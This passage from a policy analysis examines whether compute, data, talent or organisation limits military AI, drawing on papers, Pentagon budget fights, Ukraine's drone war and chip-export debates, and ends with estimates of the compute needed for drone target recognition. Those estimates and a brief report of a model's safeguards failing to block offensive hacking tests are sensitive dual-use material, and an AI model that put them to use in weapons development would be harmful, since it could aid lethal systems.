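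House appropriators called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated." House Republicans then proposed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said afterwards that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Even the ordinary defence budget for the year was unsettled on 3 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

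Senate appropriators saved part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular defence bill. The highlights in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cover munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones, and MeriTalk does not list AI infrastructure among the items moved. The bill could still include a smaller sum for it. The choice is weak evidence of how senators value compute, because much of the dispute was over procedure. Lawmakers wanted recurring purchases in the annual budget, and building data centres is closer to a single large expense.

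The Pentagon has other ways to obtain compute. In June, Michael said the Pentagon might buy fewer traditional weapons if it did not get the extra money, MeriTalk reported. This suggests that he would protect spending on newer technology. In November, the Army offered private developers land at nine bases for data centres. It would reject any proposal that did not include a power plant (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The data centres would be commercial, so the Army might still have to pay for any computing it wanted from them.

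### Compute limits as arms control

If compute limits military AI, governments could restrain it by agreeing to limit compute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) proposes research towards such agreements. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, though the paper gives their own views. They would apply the limits only to military systems, because limits on general-purpose models could harm innovation and privacy. Participating countries would build a shared system, modelled on nuclear weapons monitoring, to track how much compute each used for military AI.

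Fujimoto and Benz suspect that risk rises more closely with compute in military systems than in AI generally. They call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning to test this hypothesis, and the proposed compute limits would follow only if the experiments confirmed it.

Compute may not be the limit for autonomous weapons, because they can run on the small specialised models that Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to miss. It is more plausibly the limit for strategic planning, where a state might run thousands of agents at once.

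It would also be hard to verify how AI chips are used. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. An AI chip gives off no comparable signal, and it may draw about the same power whether it is used to plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. Inspectors could count the chips in a building, but they would need access to the software, or to records of its use, to know what the chips were for.

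Even a treaty that inspectors could verify would restrain only a military that needed more compute than the treaty allowed. If planning an air campaign took 10,000 chips, a cap of 100,000 would not prevent it.

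## The case that existing compute is already enough

Some researchers think that most dangerous military uses of AI need so little compute that no limit on it could prevent them, and that the hardware they require is already on general sale. Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, make this argument at length in *The LLM Mirage* (2026; LLM stands for large language model). They say American policy rests on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse.

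### How compute became a measure of danger

Researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, and compute was the easiest of these to count. Buchanan's paper on the AI triad then recommended it to security officials as a way to gain leverage over rivals. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI singled out models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Officials justified the order by the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a count of operations measures none of these risks. Gupta and Reddie argue that being a bottleneck for frontier research would not make compute a measure of military danger, though they do not claim that it is irrelevant.

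They also blame this substitution for unsteady policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued worldwide limits on chip exports, then announced within four months that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. That December the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. No rule had defined the military uses that officials feared, so nobody had to show that the sales were harmless.

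### Two ways round a limit

Developers can get around a limit on compute by getting more out of the chips it permits. Gupta and Reddie cite Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, two strong Chinese models developed with chips that complied with American export rules. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and sold there until Washington restricted it in 2023, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. But the H800 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, and Nvidia had mainly slowed the links between chips. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the export threshold was in the wrong place and that good engineers can work around slow links. It is much weaker evidence about what a developer could do with a tenth of the arithmetic capacity.

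The other way is to do without large models. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest LLMs, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, each roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also point to Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The Ukrainian example is stronger evidence because soldiers are using the models in a war. Zhousidun is only a set of labelled images, and a weapon that can hit a ship would take more work. Gupta and Reddie don't report how often the models find their targets in either case, which a commander would need to know before calling them good enough.

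### Judging systems by their effects

Gupta and Reddie would replace the count of computing operations with a definition of AI weaponization. The definition covers intentionally using an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either substantially easier. It also covers any system that could immediately be used in these ways, whatever its developer intended. A small recognition model could meet this definition even if a huge chatbot did not. A crop-monitoring model would not meet it if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

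To apply the definition, the government would run tests that specify the data, the measure of success, the operational conditions and the hardware. A test of target recognition might measure how many vehicles a system finds, and how many it mistakes for something else, after its camera has degraded. If tests showed that a cluster of mid-range GPUs was enough to find software vulnerabilities automatically, the Commerce Department would have to change its chip thresholds to match. The plan would keep chip controls but require officials to have evidence for the thresholds they set.

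Such tests would measure the minimum hardware needed for each job, which is the data this dispute lacks. Goodman and colleagues looked for the same minimums in 1995 but had to rely on engineers' estimates. Nobody has yet built the testing system that Gupta and Reddie propose, so their claim that small systems are the most likely to matter in war still rests on a few cases.

### Autonomous weapons and modest chips

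In an earlier paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made a narrower case. They warned that weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves would spread widely, and that blocking exports of the best GPUs would not prevent this. Drone designers must use small models no matter how many large chips their country has. Civilian robots also use the modules that run these models, and much of the software is free.

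Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI. Its Nvidia computer module performs 100 trillion operations a second, which they compare with an American export threshold of 4,800, more than 48 times as high. The two numbers are in different units, because the export rule multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's figure of 100 trillion also includes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the rule does not count. Without it, the module performs about 50 trillion, so the threshold is about 12 times as high. That gap is still wide enough to support their conclusion. They also expected China to make an equivalent module soon, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already advertised a more advanced process than the one used to make Nvidia's.

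The small models in Ukraine fit this prediction. But Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, writes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that turning a general model into a tool for target recognition takes repeated experiments, which need sustained access to a lot of compute.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect large general models to be more useful for weapons that operate with no people nearby, and they urge researchers to resist that use. Their case that existing compute is enough is thus strongest for a drone with one job, and it doesn't extend to the command systems they describe elsewhere in the paper, some of which are built on LLMs. They think the supply of good military data will limit autonomous weapons more than the supply of chips.

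### Nvidia's claim about China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar argument about a whole military in July 2025. Asked on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* whether selling the best American chips to China would strengthen Chinese weapons, he replied that the Chinese military would avoid American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time. He added that there was "plenty of computing capacity in China already", and that the country's existing supercomputers were enough for it to build its military without Nvidia.

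Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports. At a trade show earlier that year, Huang had called export control a failure and compared the loss on unsold H20 chips, another product for the Chinese market, to the size of many semiconductor companies (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). He therefore had a strong reason to say that his chips made no difference to the Chinese military. He could still be right, but he gave no figures for what that military needs.

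Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* pointed out that Chinese companies were seeking Nvidia's most powerful products, including smuggled ones, and that an owner can prevent remote disabling by disconnecting a machine from outside networks. A more damaging reply came in January 2026, when John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, said in a letter that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help and that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's models, according to the committee's statement, *Moolenaar* (2026). The Standard reported that Moolenaar accepted there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help in 2024.

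If he is right about the military use, Huang's point about dependence covers only part of the problem. An army that refuses to rely on American hardware can still copy a model that a civilian company trained on that hardware, then run it on Chinese chips. Nvidia answered that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare." Millions of chips would cover a great many drones and image-recognition jobs, but Nvidia did not list the applications it had in mind, so it is unclear whether they would cover everything.

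Huang went further in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They were discussing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its ability to find flaws in software. Huang said that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, which was abundant in China, and that China had already passed the threshold that Patel was worried about. Patel denied that there was a threshold. He thought any extra compute would help, because a million copies of a hacking model are more dangerous than a thousand, and because the country that gets the model first has time to repair its own software. Huang agreed that the United States should always be first and always have more, which seems inconsistent with the idea that extra compute makes no difference past a level both countries have reached.

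Other critics disputed claims about China's chip supply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, wrote that everyone is short of compute and that China's capacity to make even much worse chips is severely limited. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* called Chinese output meagre and dependent on foreign tools. But the number of chips in China cannot settle the question without knowing how much compute planning or hacking requires. If a limited amount is sufficient, a small output may be enough, but if more compute always helps, even a large output leaves China worse off than a rival with more.

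### Cheaper models, and open ones close behind

People who think existing compute is enough can point to the falling cost of any given level of AI ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 per cent a year, enough to halve the price over the period, so most of the fall must have come from better models and software and from sellers accepting lower margins.

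The price of a given level of AI ability falls much faster at some levels than at others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) groups models by their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In the middle range, prices dropped suddenly for closed models (those whose parameters are private) but not for open-weight models, which suggests that competition between sellers explains part of the fall.

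An army that already owns its chips benefits when AI needs less computing, but not when sellers cut their margins. The Modern War Institute article reports that the computing needed for the same performance falls about threefold a year. At this rate, an army with a tenth of the chips it needed for a task would have enough after about two years, without buying any. The same article reports that frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months.

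An army can also use open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that these can run on local machines where data must stay on the premises or the internet is unreliable, conditions common in military work. However, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and estimates of the delay differ.

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months between open-weight and closed models on its general index of ability. By May 2026 it had raised this to four months, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at under a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed on hacking tasks like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's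 *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs, which takes visual and spatial reasoning.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. With that correction, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight. The post also says that tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open-weight models may run them badly.

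The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI found that the gap on hacking tasks had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a slight widening on its general index. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leaves open whether the gap will shrink. A model with a short average lag can still be far behind on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model they had seen at offensive hacking, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels of a test on flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards blocked none of this work.

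All of this supports the weaker claim, that today's chips will suffice once better models arrive. The evidence for the stronger claim, that today's chips and models already suffice, is the small models in Ukraine and similar single-purpose systems. Huang's remark about Mythos also supports the weaker claim, because he was talking about chips that could train such a model, and China would still have to build the model.

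Supporters of the weaker claim seldom mention that an army waiting for better open-weight models relies on somebody else to train them on a great deal of compute and then publish them. Chinese companies now release many of the best, so the US government cannot easily stop the supply, but a company can decide to keep its next model private. Chips to run the new models may also be hard to get, since Epoch AI reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

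### Enough to do harm and enough to prevail

The main reply to Gupta and Reddie is that doing harm takes less compute than defeating a rival that has more of it. For example, a state may have enough compute to sink a ship and still lose the war at sea.

Gupta and Reddie offer a partial answer by measuring military value in exchange ratios, which compare the cost of destroying something with the cost of replacing or defending it. If weapons worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy equipment worth millions, a poorer state can wear down a richer one without matching its data centres. They think the United States is especially exposed because it has put so much of its money into a few expensive ships and aircraft.

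Suppose a drone costs $2,000 and an armoured vehicle $4 million. If one drone in ten hits, each destroyed vehicle costs the attacker $20,000. A small recognition model that raises the rate to four in ten cuts this to $5,000. If the defender then uses its larger supply of compute to direct interceptors that stop 95 per cent of the drones, only one drone in 50 hits and each destroyed vehicle costs the attacker $100,000, which is still a fortieth of the vehicle's price. On cost alone, the attacker's small model is still enough. But destroying 1,000 vehicles now takes 50,000 drones instead of 2,500, and an attacker who can't build that many will do expensive damage without stopping the vehicles' advance.

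The argument that existing compute is enough works for a state that wants to deter an attack by making the attacker's likely losses too high, and it works best where the defender cannot turn extra compute into better protection. It is weaker for a state that has to take territory or control the air, because the capability that state needs depends on what its opponent does. Gupta and Reddie's own definition includes an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", and a test against a fixed standard cannot show that one side has an advantage over another. Some of the tests they propose come closer by adding jamming and simulated losses.

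The case that existing compute is enough is weaker still for hacking, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once the defender has fixed it. Gupta and Reddie count automated hacking among the dangers that limits on compute can miss, and they are probably right about attacks on neglected systems. But they give no reason to think that existing compute is enough against an opponent who is searching the same software for flaws with more machines.

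Dotterrer also observes that ideas and models spread within months, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hardware. If both sides can download similar models, he argues in the Modern War Institute article, the advantage goes to whoever has the compute to run and adapt them in the field, the engineers to do it, and an organisation that can put the results into service quickly. Cheap, open models would then make compute matter more between rivals, unless a lack of engineers or a slow organisation held them back first.

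## The case that something other than compute runs out first

An army that has a good model and the chips to run it may still lack images to train the model on, people who can fit it into their work, or missiles to fire at the targets it finds. Several researchers think a shortage of this kind will usually stop a military before a shortage of compute does. They disagree about which one, and most of their evidence comes from the United States, which has more compute than any other country and is therefore where other inputs are most likely to run out first.

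### Data and agreed judgments

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay borrows from economics the idea that a decision takes data, a prediction, a judgment about what matters, and an action. A weather model can predict rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Today's AI automates the prediction. As better chips and algorithms make predictions cheaper, data and judgment become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them. On this view, extra compute mostly adds predictions, which are already getting cheaper.

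Companies have succeeded with AI where they have plenty of data and people agree on the goal. A ride-hailing app has records of a great many trips, and nobody disputes that a quick route is better than a slow one. Militaries lack comparable data on war because wars are rare and differ from one another, and because enemies hide, lie and change their methods. Commanders, allies and politicians also disagree about the aims of a war and about which targets are legitimate, and better predictions don't settle those disagreements.

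Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback, slow change, and no need for common sense or long chains of reasoning. War comes close to meeting only one, a tolerance for error, and doesn't meet even that in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Language models have weakened parts of this 2017 list, because they can reason through long problems and draw on broad background knowledge, though not always reliably. The conditions about data and slow change have held up better.

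Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated defence against Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it, even with unlimited resources. Programmers would have had to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, the Soviets could have changed both when they attacked, and the first realistic test would have been the war. A model that learns from examples handles unexpected inputs better than the hand-written rules Parnas had in mind, but its developers still can't collect examples from a war that hasn't happened.

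Lindsay expects AI to do well where armies resemble other large organisations, as in logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. This is a large exception because intelligence analysis includes sorting intercepted messages, one job that could use thousands of AI agents. He also expects armies that use more AI to depend more on people to obtain the data, repair the software and decide what it should predict.

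### Eight barriers to American drones

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case to examine what slows the U.S. military's adoption of AI. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, academics and people in defence companies. He sorts the barriers into eight kinds without ranking them by size, and considers how an all-out war with a country such as China would affect each one.

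| Barrier | Example | In an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent help, but may not solve the hardest problems |
| Culture | The Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters for over a decade, though some units left the drones at home when they deployed | Gives way once the consequences are plain |
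| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Speeds up |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer says building drones in America, with limits on Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much | Output grows, but some parts remain unavailable |
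| Testing | The Navy took six years after the first flight to clear the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter | Speeds up, but systems still need to be reasonably safe |
| Integration | A warship's captain, unsure about using AI in combat, delayed a software update in 2024 | Remains difficult |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | People still approve the use of force |

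Component supply and manufacturing would be among the longest-lasting barriers. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earths. Drones also need many simple chips for flight control, radio and sensors. Steckler expects China to dominate the market for these chips, although the United States and its allies lead in the processors that run AI. A shortage of simple chips could therefore stop a drone factory even if it had enough AI processors.

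The one encouraging exception is SpektreWorks, a small American company that won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later, but it is unclear whether the company can build it in large numbers.

Even with enough drones, the military would have to change its doctrine, reorganise its units, train operators and set up new supply lines. Replicator delivered drones without new doctrine or organisation, so units received no guidance on how to use them. The US Army's new drone course lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say pilots need about three months to become even minimally effective with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by video.

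Steckler expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and cheaper to test, but to face similar obstacles, because language models still make things up, some officers distrust them, and units have to fit them into their work. His evidence here is thinner, and some of it counts against his view. He cites an official who said image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. Steckler replies that central headquarters run Maven, and that changing thousands of units is much harder. He also reports that Ukraine's cloud access, data centres and field servers are under strain as it adds more AI, which is consistent with the idea that an army that adopts AI quickly reaches its compute limit sooner.

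### Electricity and the capacity to adopt

The history of electricity supports Steckler's distinction between one successful headquarters and a whole military. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, treat both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and depend on changes in everything around them. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on factory productivity until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around separate motors. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. This prediction concerns AI's spread through a whole military, so Maven's rapid gains don't refute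 it.

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out who benefits most from electricity. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904 and had good electric mines, but Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. One of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had 25 telephones. The Germans listened in on Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

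To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain in this area, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a wide base of engineers who can adapt a technology to many uses matters more than star researchers or the most advanced technology.

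But Russia was short of electrical equipment as well as engineers. It imported vital parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the war cut off the supply. Until 1930 it also generated less electricity per person than Britain had in 1910. If generating capacity is the counterpart of compute, the comparison fits the view that compute is the limit almost as well as the view that talent is. Ding and Dafoe count infrastructure as part of the industrial base, so they don't claim to separate it from talent. They also warn against generalising from a single case.

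Horowitz's more general theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is that a state needs two things to adopt a military innovation: the money to buy or build it, and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Compute falls mainly under the first. The theory leaves open which requirement is harder to meet, and Ding and Dafoe note that Horowitz has also suggested that only the wealthiest countries may be able to afford the compute for the most advanced AI.

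More recently he has emphasised organisation. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI competition. Their best example is a Pentagon programme to link command centres, which produced a usable system in 18 months and spread it worldwide six months later. They credit engineers who worked directly with the users and changed procedures along with the software. Plumb used to head the office that led the programme, and she and Horowitz object to that office's demotion.

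Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, similarly says in Fortune (2026) that the project worked because senior leaders fought for it and dismantled old ways of working instead of adding AI to them. Both accounts come from people describing their own successes, and neither includes a comparison with a programme that reorganised just as thoroughly but had too few chips.

### How to tell which constraint binds

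It is easier to show that an input is scarce than to show that it is the binding constraint. Militaries can rarely add one input at a time and observe the result, but each candidate constraint would leave recognisable signs if it were the binding one.

Data are the binding constraint if a model improves with new examples but not with more chips. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a think-tank study from 2023, reports that a Maven model trained on clear desert scenes performed worse over snow. More desert images would not have helped much, and more chips probably wouldn't have either, though nobody reported testing that. Maven employed 400 people to label images, and a recognition model needs tens of thousands of labelled examples of each kind of object.

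Developers can use compute to generate artificial images, but in 2023 CSIS judged that method mostly immature. A military may also have the right data but be unable to use them. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said that its data were unlabelled and "spread out all over the place." China probably lacks the right data in the first place, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

If skilled people are the constraint, a unit that gets more of them should produce more with the equipment it already has. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting, which suggests that additional pilots were still useful. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends placing engineers inside Air Force units. But a unit that seems short of experts may be failing to use the ones it has. CSIS found an AI specialist with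 a doctorate who had to supervise more than 40 people. Hiring a second specialist might have helped less than giving the first one fewer people to manage.

An integration problem shows up as finished software or working equipment that nobody uses. Security approval for new software routinely takes 6 to 18 months across the US government. CSIS contrasts this with two Ukrainian volunteers who built a program for spotting camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers within weeks. But equipment can also go unused because it is bad. The Army units that left their Shadow drones behind had more reliable aircraft available.

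Testing can cause the same delay. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by about half, according to that article, or by nearly three-quarters, according to Steckler.

When munitions are the binding constraint, approving more targets does not increase the number of strikes. The American strikes on Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, far below the 5,000 that Maven could reportedly process. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that targeting software did not limit the number of strikes. The limit could have been munitions, aircraft, approvals or a lack of targets worth hitting.

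Command authority is the binding constraint if a crew has a confirmed target and a weapon ready but no permission to fire. Records of when crews asked for permission and when commanders answered would show this directly. Pilots told Steckler they waited five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Governments impose this limit on purpose. Loosening it would produce more strikes, but might also kill more civilians and make a war harder to win.

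### Whether agents or war would remove the barriers

People who stress compute can reply that AI will do much of the work that forces lack the staff to do. Agents could label images, connect new models to old equipment and write the documents that security officials require. Plumb and Horowitz think AI can already cut the time it takes to draft contracts from weeks to hours. A force with spare chips could then make up for a shortage of staff, as the imaginary image cell did, until compute became the constraint.

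Agents can relieve some shortages better than others. An agent can write a security document, but an official still has to sign it. One such official told CSIS that a wrong approval could easily damage a career, far more than a wrong refusal. Agents also cannot supply missing battery materials. Steckler notes that their accuracy is still uneven, so people have to check their work.

Replacing scarce skills may also take very little compute, in which case compute would not be the constraint. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remain imprecise. One Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance modules for $300 each.

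Another reply is that armies adopt new technology faster during war. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones as too crude, then gave in to demand from the front. Ukraine also cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that scarcity has led America's adversaries to more lethal choices than America's well-funded procurement allows.

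Steckler agrees that an all-out war would quickly weaken political, bureaucratic and cultural resistance, but he argues that reform begun after the fighting starts may come too late. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and still lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In Iraq, the United States took years to supply enough mine-resistant vehicles, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay. Even a proven weapon takes time to put into regular use. Washington agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Steckler concludes that what a military has built, tested and practised with beforehand will matter far more than what it can improvise.

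How much this matters depends on the length of the war. Ukraine has had years to adapt. A war lasting a few weeks would leave no time to retrain brigades, replace Chinese batteries or build data centres, so Steckler's argument for preparing early applies to compute as well.

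## How much compute military AI tasks take

How early a force has to start buying chips depends on how many it will need, and no military has published full figures for that. Public information allows a rough estimate for three common tasks: recognising targets on board a drone, searching imagery in a data centre, and doing staff work with language models.

The estimates for data-centre work assume that an H100 sustains roughly 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a tenth of its peak of about 989 trillion. Chips run far below their peak because data takes time to arrive from memory and requests come in bursts.

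### Recognising targets on a drone

A detection model draws a labelled box around each object it recognises in an image. Researchers grade these models by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a model finds more of the objects, gives fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown's CSET, compared such models with the chips that drones, satellites and cars can carry. Its figures for YOLOv7, a family of open detectors from 2022, show how much computation each gain in accuracy requires.

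| YOLOv7 version | Parameters | Operations per image | Operations per second for 30 images a second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 6.2 million | 14 billion | 0.4 trillion | 38.7 |
| Standard | 37 million | 105 billion | 3.1 trillion | 51.4 |
| Largest | 152 million | 843 billion | 25 trillion | 56.8 |

The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia module that draws 7 to 15 watts, performs 2.56 trillion 16-bit operations a second by Miller and Lohn's count. That is enough to run the smallest version of the model on live video, but not the largest. An H100 could run the largest, but it draws 350 watts, more than twice the roughly 150 watts that a one-kilogram quadcopter uses to hover. Miller and Lohn concluded that small drones had to use the smallest version, which scores about a third lower than the largest.

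That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, partly because the chip speeds behind it leave out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the neural-network arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. The H100, for example, is listed at 205 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its peak with tensor cores. The V-Bat drone's Orin NX module can do about 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second using its tensor cores. If it sustained a fifth of that, it could run the largest version of YOLOv7 at about 12 images a second, though the lower precision would reduce accuracy somewhat.

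Detectors have also become more efficient. The smallest version of YOLO11, which Ultralytics released in 2024, scores 39.5 on the same benchmark with 6.5 billion operations per image, less than half as many as the smallest YOLOv7 needs. The next size up scores 47 with about 22 billion.

A drone could now run even a small language model. In 2023 Miller and Lohn found that the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models used up the capacity of many data-centre GPUs. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, half of the Orin Nano's memory. The module has to read all 4 gigabytes to generate each token, so its memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second limits it to at most 17 tokens a second. That is fast enough to interpret a short order or describe a camera image, though a model of this size is much less capable than a frontier model.

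Such modules are cheap. Steckler gives a price of $300 for a complete Ukrainian guidance module, and Nvidia cut the price of its Orin Nano developer kit to $249 in December 2024. In Ukraine a pilot typically picks the target and the module follows it through the last part of the flight, when jamming is worst. Following a target the pilot has already picked takes less computation than searching a landscape for one.

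Gupta and Reddie say an H200 is 14 times as powerful as Ukraine's Jetson Orins. That ratio fits the largest Orin module, which can draw up to 60 watts. But an H200 is about 100 times as powerful as the Orin Nano, so their comparison may overstate how much computing power a cheap drone carries. Older chips can also be enough. The Russian Lancet attack drone tracks targets with a Jetson TX2, a 2016 module that performs about 1.3 trillion operations a second. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief singled out the Lancet as particularly hard to defend against.

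The electricity needed for onboard computing limits some drones more than others. Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026) argues that when jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone has to process everything on board, which drains its battery much faster. The article cites American exercises in the Pacific in which drones that had loitered for hours quickly ran out of power, but it gives no measurements. A 15-watt computing module would shorten the quadcopter's half-hour flight by less than three minutes. A small winged drone that cruises on 50 watts would lose about 40 minutes of a three-hour flight, which could matter on a long patrol over water.

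Training a detector also takes little compute. A standard public dataset has 118,000 labelled photographs, and developers typically pass through it 300 times. In each pass, training on an image takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Training the standard YOLOv7 would therefore take about 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 31 hours on one H100. Developers have to experiment repeatedly, as Dotterrer points out, but 100 experiments would occupy 100 chips for the same 31 hours.

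Poor data reduces accuracy more than small chips do. Miller and Lohn cite researchers who tested detectors on images closer to real conditions and found that performance fell by 40 to 45 per cent, which is more than the difference between the largest and smallest YOLOv7 models. Labelled images from the relevant battlefield might recover most of that loss, but a larger chip would not.

For a whole army, the number of modules matters more than their speed. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year. Putting an Orin Nano on every one would cost roughly $800 million a year at the developer kit's price. The modules could do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 33,000 H100s, a thousandth of the world's stock of AI chips. But an attack drone destroys its module when it hits, while a data-centre chip can work for years. An army that puts AI on its drones therefore has to keep replacing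 the chips, as it does ammunition, and could suffer within weeks if a factory stopped making them.

### Searching imagery in a data centre

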